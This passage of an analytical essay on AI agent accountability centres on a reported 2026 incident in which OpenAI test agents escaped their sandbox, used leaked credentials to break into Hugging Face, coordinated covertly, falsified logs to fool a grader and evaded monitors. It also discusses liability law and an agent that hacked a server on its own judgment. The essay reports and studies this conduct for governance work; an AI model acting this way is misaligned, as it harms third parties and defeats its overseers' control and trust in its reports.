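Although every log is complete and every signature is valid, the trace does not identify a single cause. Reversing either the flight change or the hotel change would have prevented the problem. If both count as mistakes, both are decisive under the definition of Zhang and colleagues, and under the benchmark's rule the earlier one gets the blame. Had the hotel agent acted a minute sooner, the blame would have moved from one company to the other, even though both agents would have made the same changes. If the changes were only seconds apart, a clock error could determine which company is blamed.

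Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed it, because the system could still have recovered until then. When one agent invents a fact and a checking agent lets it through, Who&When would blame the first agent and Chen and colleagues would blame the checker. In Nadia's case, they would blame the travel agent if its job included checking the whole itinerary. If nobody had that job, it isn't obvious whom to blame under their rule.

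The opposite difficulty arises when either of two actions would have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose two agents independently publish the same confidential file within a second of each other. If only one had been stopped, the file would still have leaked, so neither action counts as a cause under a test that changes one action and holds everything else fixed.

Experts disagree even about less contrived cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three specialists to mark every step that had helped to cause each of 289 failures, without telling them what a correct approach to the task would have been. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. For example, one specialist might expect an agent to search the web first, while another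 might accept it starting with code. The paper concludes that models score badly on benchmarks like Who&When partly because the benchmarks treat reasonable answers as wrong.

The annotators who worked with Chen and colleagues followed a shared rule and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies set different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. But a shared rule can produce agreement by deciding in advance where responsibility lies, and people who chose another rule could agree just as well on a different agent.

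In and colleagues suggest giving developers a ranked list of contributing steps instead of a single culprit. This helps developers fix the problem, since Nadia's case has several possible fixes and the easiest may be a check on the whole itinerary. The list is less helpful for deciding which company should pay for her night in another hotel. If she had hired the two agents separately, neither company could have made that check, because neither would have seen both bookings.

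## A test case: OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation reached the internet and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved. The two companies worked it out on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

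Ownership was unusually simple in this case because OpenAI was the agents' principal, operator and vendor. This was singular governance, the setting where oversight should be easiest. But Hugging Face did not know the agents, which came from the open internet and used other people's credentials. They had found login details that users had accidentally left in public and used them to enter four accounts on four services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Tracing those credentials to their owners would have led to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

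The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards turned off to see the models' full abilities. Two models took part in the intrusion: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form, and an internal research model, which carried out most of it.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the following sequence:

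| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared internal service | Unaware |
| Late May | An internal team notices the messages, and that agents have reached the internet without permission | Unaware |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | Unaware |
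| 4–7 July | The shared service fails late on 4 July. Staff find that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and resume the tests | Unaware |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the intrusion | Staff detect and contain it |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests | Still does not know who was responsible |
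| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and recognise that they are investigating one event | The same |

After the outage, OpenAI's staff fixed the service, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave each other messages on the rebuilt service.

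While investigating the alert of 19 July, which did not concern Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

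The sources differ slightly on dates. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026) puts OpenAI's contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. The table of events in OpenAI's report lists an agent writing a file to the shared service on 20 April, but the main text starts on 8 May. The ten days in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* run from the start of the intrusion on 11 July to OpenAI's confirmation around 21 July.

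### What the records made possible

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which covers 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. This period starts two days before OpenAI's date for the intrusion because it includes the agents' preparations on another party's server. The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds over the four and a half days.

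None of this required the agents to carry identifiers. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside server they were using as a base. It matched these with logs from its own platform and used an AI model to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted. This was partly luck, since Hugging Face would have had only its own logs if the agents had stored theirs elsewhere or deleted them.

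Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI reduced days of analysis to hours. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the models refused to process logs full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

At that point Hugging Face knew a great deal about what the intruder had done but very little about its identity, and could not tell whether someone had bypassed the safeguards on a hosted model or was running an open-weight one. OpenAI's records provided the missing information, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the detailed account Hugging Face published in late July.

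OpenAI's records also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had inferred that they were trying to steal the answers to the evaluation. Only OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning, which researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined over six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers. According to the report, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained the answers honestly. OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

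Task difficulty also played a part. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Investigators would not have learned any of this by identifying the owner.

### What remained incomplete

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack. The agents chose their own names, which at first confused the investigators, who took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it usually meant an agent coordinating much of the work. While active, that agent sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Although the agents are now known to be OpenAI's, there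 is no simple answer to which of them attacked Hugging Face.

The investigators examined about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Their data was missing a small fraction of the activity. Many agents stopped at once around the start of 12 July, which helps explain why the attack faded before Hugging Face cut off access the next day, but the investigators could not explain why the agents stopped.

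In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the log. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification. OpenAI's report says that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, because OpenAI had given them the transcripts that contained the false entries.

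In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found activity that OpenAI's August report had not fully described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that, as early as 13 May, OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents seemed to be looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. The August report does mention that an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed login that day to look for a missing file.

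The outside experts attributed the activity to OpenAI's agents because it closely resembled what those agents had done elsewhere. This method requires no identifier, but investigators need a known case for comparison. Outsiders have also linked OpenAI's agents to other incidents, some of which OpenAI acknowledged only after third parties reported them publicly.

### Why nobody at OpenAI noticed

The METR and Redwood review answers this only in part, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Its findings do make it less likely that the agents were hiding from people. They discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning and recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. When they falsified records, the reasoning the investigators saw was always about fooling the automated scorer. A person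 who read the right passage would probably have understood it.

OpenAI's report explains why nobody did. The company had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but had focused it on agents that write code for OpenAI's staff, not on research tests like this one. There would have been too much for people to read, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's existing monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation.

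On 27 June the alert worked, and the OpenAI staff who responded correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and to agents using the shared service as a message board. They still advised that the run could continue, so a lack of monitoring does not explain the decision. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but knowing the source may have reassured them, because these agents were supposed to be practising hacking.

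### What other measures would have changed

Signing the test agents' outgoing requests, as Web Bot Auth would allow, would have made a difference mainly if the sites they visited had turned away unsigned requests. In principle, Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI from the first suspicious request if every request had been signed. But OpenAI had not meant the agents to have open internet access, so they left by a route where nobody would have thought to attach a signature. They then worked through other people's servers and accounts, where a signature would probably have been lost anyway. Separate credentials for each agent inside OpenAI would have been more practical. Many agents shared one login to the internal service, which made them harder to tell apart.

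A contact point for victims could have saved up to a week in tracing the intrusion to OpenAI. When Hugging Face contained the intrusion, it had a list of stolen credentials and the name of an account the intruder had used, but did not know which company to ask about them, and it reported the attack to the police. If the large AI vendors had agreed to search their records for such details on request, much as Chocron and colleagues propose for planted markers, OpenAI might have found the match days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have limited the harm to OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

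The contact point would have to be for exchanging evidence, because ordinary contact was not enough. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, neither company realised that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

Shared incident reports might have helped earlier. A warning in May that agents were using exposed Hugging Face logins could have led Hugging Face to look for other cases. But a company can report only what it has noticed and understood, and the people at OpenAI who saw the early signs do not seem to have understood them. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users'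 intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

Of these measures, only better reading of the existing logs had a good chance of preventing the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident closely, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar one. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one in June did not. At that time, staff had to find a reason to stop the run. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

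### Successful tracing, failed oversight

The events of 20 July should encourage supporters of traceability. The companies identified the operator of hundreds of anonymous agents that day by comparing a few credentials and account names. Investigators then used the logs to reconstruct the attack in detail and correct the first theory of its motive. Most of the delay came before anyone knew whom to ask, and a better system of identifiers and contacts is meant to remove that kind of delay.

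The result may not carry over to less cooperative operators. OpenAI had kept its logs, approached Hugging Face and admitted responsibility a day after linking its agents to the attack. A criminal running the same models on private machines would have done none of this, and Hugging Face might still not know who attacked it.

The failure inside OpenAI is harder for supporters of this remedy to explain. For nearly ten weeks, from the first message on 12 May to the alert on 19 July, OpenAI owned the agents, controlled their environment and held their logs, so an outside identifier would have given it no information it could not already find. Its internal traceability was poor, because its agents shared a login and reports from one team did not reach another. This may have slowed the response in July, but it does not explain why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, when they knew it was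 responsible.

The incident is therefore strong evidence that traceability is not sufficient for oversight, even under the most favourable form of governance. It is also fairly good evidence that traceability helps, though mostly by limiting and explaining harm that has already begun. This evidence comes from one company's test environment and may not generalise. OpenAI had removed safeguards that its commercial products have, and it found in later experiments that the safeguards in one of those products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

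### Consequences for OpenAI

OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July, and also stopped work on models derived from it. It also paused some other work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Its new restrictions on research tests include less network access and stronger isolation of risky code.

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details about the incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. By the start of October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had begun an inquiry covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes the inquiry as the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents.

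California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and then served his own subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that this created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. In a statement reported by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

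Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of hiding the full extent of its violations. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports on the incident.

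Schneier asked in August why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that also began as an experiment and escaped. California's suit instead concerns how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, so the state does not need to establish which of the 700 agents did what, or what any of them intended.

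## Accountability: what is needed besides a name

Hugging Face and OpenAI compared evidence on 20 July and established whose agents had carried out the attack, but not whether OpenAI had to explain itself to anyone or what would happen if its explanation was poor. State attorneys general and federal regulators later took up those questions, using powers that logs and identifiers could not have given them.

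*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question and judge it. The actor may also face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as damaging publicity. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because an actor that risks nothing is only providing information.

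Suppose investigators have fully traced the agent that harassed Tom to stop him cancelling his subscription. They know which company ran it and have every log. The trace provides some of what accountability requires:

| Requirement | What the trace provides | What Tom still needs |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | The company's name | A rule that makes the company answer for its agent |
| A forum | Nothing | A court or regulator with authority over the company |
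| An explanation | What the agent did, and perhaps why | The company's reasons for giving it that goal |
| Questions | Material to base them on | Someone with the power to demand answers |
| Judgement | Evidence | A standard that separates persuasion from harassment |
| Consequences | Nothing | A penalty or compensation that someone can enforce |

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains that technical standards can define what evidence an agent must leave behind, but governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalties are.

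Accountability also differs from transparency, because a company can publish its logs without anyone having the power to question it. The METR and Redwood review of the July attack fell somewhere between the two. The investigators could ask questions and publish their conclusions, but the only consequence they could impose was bad publicity.

Being accountable for a harm is also different from causing it or deserving blame for it. Whoever planted the text that led to Nadia's $495 booking deserves blame but may never have to answer to anyone. The booking agent's operator may have to answer for the booking even if it took every reasonable precaution.

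### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He wanted to judge each official by whether they helped cause the outcome and acted voluntarily.

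Even more parties shape what an AI agent does. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an example from a working group that Singapore's media and technology regulator convened. A user tells her assistant agent to sign her up at midnight for a class, but the server that holds her data is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. Its written reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The model's developer, the maker of the agent's tools, the cloud host and the user each controlled part of what happened, and none of them told the agent to hack anything.

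In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) later recommended making the problem more manageable by describing the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to name the person who caused the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but possible to name those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the Singapore example, an investigator could ask who gave the agent tools that could break into a server, and who let it take drastic steps without approval.

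Thompson accepts that these individual faults may together account for only part of the harm. He therefore proposes that after a failure, specific people be made responsible for monitoring the organisation's structure and changing it when needed. If the structure failed again, they would answer for it, however many others contributed. OpenAI's new procedure for pausing activity after a serious alert partly meets this proposal, because it sets out what staff should do. Thompson's approach would also require a named person to answer for whether the procedure works.

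Courts often avoid the problem of many hands by holding the whole organisation to account. This may be enough for Tom, who wants compensation and does not care which employee chose the agent's goal. Thompson objects to stopping there, because employees who never expect to be held responsible have less reason to prevent the next failure. His own solution requires someone with the authority to appoint an overseer, and nobody has that authority in an open environment.

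### Machines that surprise their makers

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can be held responsible for some actions of learning machines, however few people were involved. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally transfers control of a machine to its operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

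A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement, because nobody can specify its behaviour in advance. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this failure, and making errors is part of how the lift learns. The argument also applies to most current agents, even though their models do not change after training. Their instructions, stored memories and the web pages they read can lead them to do things that nobody predicted.

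The obvious reply is that someone decided to deploy the machine. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

The law can also require a company to pay without finding that it deserves blame. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is for a victim who mainly wants compensation. Where the law does require fault, a company can be liable if it could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if it could not have foreseen exactly how the harm happened. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* adds that such intrusions may become easier to prove foreseeable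 as more agents break into other companies' systems.

### The human supervisor

Naming a human supervisor for every agent would close the gap only on paper. Matthias gives the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. Supervision also fails when the machine has better information than the supervisor or acts too fast to supervise.

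*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate hearing in September that speed and volume often rule out detailed supervision of AI agents too. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that a technology executive told an industry conference that some people already have more than a hundred agents working for them. Over an eight-hour day, someone supervising a hundred agents would have less than five minutes for each.

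*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such a person, as the nearest human operator, can take the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. This protects the technological system, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Plant managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

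Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. So did the safety driver in another of the paper's examples, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. A person in a moral crumple zone can be at fault, but the danger is that once there is someone to blame, nobody examines the decisions that left so much depending on that person.

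Naming a supervisor therefore settles whom to question first, but it may only shift the blame. Suppose the company that harassed Tom had listed a junior marketing employee as the agent's supervisor. If she could see the messages, had time to read a reasonable sample and could switch the agent off without asking permission, it is fair to ask why she didn't stop it. If she could do none of these things, the people who set the agent's goal and gave her the job have more to explain. A regulator could check in advance whether supervisors can do these things by asking the company when a supervisor last stopped an agent and how it treated that supervisor afterwards.

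### When the threat of a sanction deters

The accountability premise also requires that the expectation of having to answer changes how people use agents. In the simplest model, an owner who cares only about money will refrain from misusing an agent if:

`p × q × S > G`

Here `p` is the chance that someone traces the act to the owner, `q` is the chance of a sanction once that has happened, `S` is the size of the sanction and `G` is the gain from the misuse. Suppose the gain is $10,000:

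| Owner | p | q | S | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to trace | 0.05 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $2,500 |
| Easier to trace | 0.5 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Nearly insolvent, with $8,000 to lose | 0.5 | 0.5 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| In a country whose courts rarely cooperate | 0.5 | 0.02 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Broke no rule | 0.5 | 0 | $100,000 | $0 |

Better tracing makes a large difference for an ordinary owner, whose expected sanction exceeds the gain from misuse once the chance of being traced passes 20 per cent. For the last three owners in the table, even perfect tracing would only double the expected sanction, leaving it smaller than the gain. The threat of prison might deter the insolvent owner, and bad publicity might restrain an owner who has broken no rule but depends on customers' goodwill.

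Accidents are harder to deter than deliberate misuse, because most careless decisions do no harm. Suppose a company can save $10,000 by leaving out a safeguard, which raises the chance of a serious incident from 1 to 6 per cent. With the better tracing in the table, the expected sanction for an incident is $25,000. Leaving out the safeguard makes an incident five percentage points more likely, so it adds only $1,250 to the company's expected sanctions. If the company considered only sanctions, the sanction itself would have to exceed $800,000 for the safeguard to be worth its cost.

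### How the law assigns liability

As of late 2026, the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so courts apply older rules. These rules work best when an agent makes a promise or a purchase. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, and made the airline pay for the chatbot's wrong answer about a discount. The law firm Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach similar results, according to its review *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Nearly every state has adopted a uniform law under which a contract can bind someone whose software agreed to it, even if no person reviewed the deal.

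The hotel could therefore probably hold Nadia to the $495 booking. Her position would be weaker still if she discovered the non-refundable rate and stayed in the room anyway. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that under agency law, the rules about acting for others, someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. Nadia might get more help from her credit card. The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told the same industry conference that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. It is less clear whether a purchase within Nadia's own limits would count as fraudulent.

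Accountability is harder to establish when the harm is to strangers. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the injury. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and according to law firms cited by The Indian Express, no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program carries out an intrusion. In August, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under that act against Perplexity, whose agents had entered private Amazon customer accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling does not settle what happens when nobody wanted the intrusion. A victim may also decide not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, for example, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI.

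Other US rulings have only allowed claims to go forward. In 2025, a Florida federal court let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. A California federal court has let a job applicant pursue the theory that Workday, which sells AI screening tools, can be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. Neither ruling decides who pays when an autonomous agent harms a stranger.

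California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature gives the example of a pedestrian hurt after a company's navigation system decides to accelerate. The pedestrian would win, whatever the system had "decided", but only by proving that the company's design or testing was flawed.

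The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes some claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, so a company would gain little by withholding its logs. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not use the directive against OpenAI. They can claim only for injury, damage to property or loss of personal data, so Nadia could not use it to recover the price of a room.

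Contracts can shift the cost again. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms do not normally bind someone like Tom, who is not a party to the contract and can still sue the provider, but they may determine whether the provider or its business customer finally pays. A small business could end up paying for a flaw in a model it cannot inspect.

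### Strict liability, insurance and registration

Several proposals would make a sanction more likely once investigators have traced an act. In October, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says it would extend the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. This would reduce the problem of intent, but courts would have to decide what makes an agent reckless.

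Strict liability would make a company pay without proof that it was careless. Hawley has argued for holding AI developers to the same standard as manufacturers of faulty products, and an earlier bill would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The less a victim has to prove about the company's conduct, the more the outcome depends on naming the right company, so mistakes in attribution would become more costly. It is also unclear who should pay when several parties have modified an open-source model, a problem experts raised at a congressional panel (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

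With compulsory insurance, people harmed by an agent could be paid even if its owner was bankrupt. The same panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which operators of US nuclear plants must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. But insurance can also weaken deterrence, because the owner no longer bears the full loss. An insurer could counter this by charging more to companies with poor safeguards. To set the price, it would need records of past incidents, and few companies have published any.

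Registration would help victims find someone to hold responsible. In June, Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which he introduced in July. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, the draft would let the Federal Trade Commission create a registry of companies that sell agent software and certify its privacy and security protections. People could use these companies to show that a human owns an agent. Agents would also have a duty of loyalty to their users (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). That duty would give a court a standard for judging a travel-booking agent that accepted a commission to book Nadia a worse room, even if the booking was within her limits.

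### Agents without an owner

All these rules need a person or company to apply to. An agent can keep running after its owner is gone, for example if a sole trader dies with months of computing time already paid for. Existing law partly covers this, because an executor takes charge of a dead person's property and a liquidator does the same for a failed company. But the executor may not know the agent exists, and the liquidator may find no money to compensate the people the agent harmed.

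Governments have faced similar problems with oil wells whose owners have gone bankrupt. Many US states require drilling companies to post a bond, which pays for sealing the well if the company disappears. A registry could require a similar bond from people who run agents for long periods. The bond would pay for someone to find the agent and shut it down, and perhaps for some of the damage.

An agent might also never have had an ordinary owner. Reid and colleagues list populations of agents that replicate without any principal's approval as one of their concerns. If an agent copied itself onto rented computers, investigators might still trace the copy to the original's developer or operator, and California's rule would stop either from blaming the agent's autonomy. The hardest case would be a copy of an open-weight model that had been modified by many people and paid for its own computing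 with money it had earned. Investigators might trace it to dozens of contributors, none of whom had started it or could stop it.

Such cases have led to proposals to make the agent itself answerable. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, which would also give victims an entity to sue. But an A-corp has human owners, so it would not help with an agent that nobody owns, unless that agent had some reason to join one.

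The law professor Daniel Gervais and his co-author John Nay consider personhood unnecessary. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* reports their argument that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and could likewise treat an agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people behind it. They suggest considering factors such as how far the agent went beyond its instructions and how persistently it pursued its goal. This could help with the missing intent in hacking cases, but only if there are people behind the agent.

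Personhood could also make accountability worse. If each risky agent were a separate legal person with little money, its owners could keep the profits and leave victims to sue an agent that could not pay. Owners could thus deliberately recreate the problem of the insolvent owner. Requiring each agent to hold enough capital or insurance would reduce the risk, but an agent that had escaped everyone's control would be unlikely to comply.

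Shipping law offers an alternative that does not require deciding whether an agent is a person. A creditor who cannot find a ship's owner can often bring a claim against the ship itself, and a court can have the ship seized and sold. A legislature could allow similar claims against an agent's money and computing accounts, and victims would be paid from whatever the agent held. If the agent held nothing, the court could at most order the companies hosting it to switch it off.

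## Agents outside the scheme, and the price of bringing them in

A court can fine an agent's owner, or order a host to switch the agent off, only if someone can find the owner or the host. The coverage premise is that the agents that matter carry identifiers and leave records, but few developers seem to have arranged for websites to recognise their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products, such as ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. The developers of only seven published both a stable name and a range of network addresses that a website could use to recognise the agent's requests.

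These figures count products at the end of 2025, and nobody knows how many agents were running on each. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and letters from developers and did not test the agents, so some may identify themselves even if this is undocumented. But the Index covers well-known products whose makers have reputations to protect, and agents that people assemble and run themselves are probably harder to recognise.

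### Who could issue identifiers

An identity scheme covers only those who join it, and no issuer has the authority to make every agent join. A vendor, a marketplace or a government can issue identifiers to some agents, but a hotel in Lisbon, for example, does not have to accept them and has little reason to trust an issuer it has never heard of.

Private companies are adding more protocols to choose from. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes x401, a protocol that lets a service check who authorised an agent's action, and another from the American Arbitration Association that records the legal terms of a deal. The makers of x401 designed it to work with any issuer, so each service still has to decide which issuers to trust.

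Model vendors are in the best position to cover many agents quickly. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could together reach most of the best-known agents. They could not reach agents that run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without a vendor's account. As Biometric Update points out, a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them.

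Many people have good reasons to run their own agents. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with an open-weight model on its own computers because the leading commercial models refused to help. A scheme could include such agents, whichever model they use, by registering the person who runs them, but only if that person comes forward.

### Withdrawing a credential

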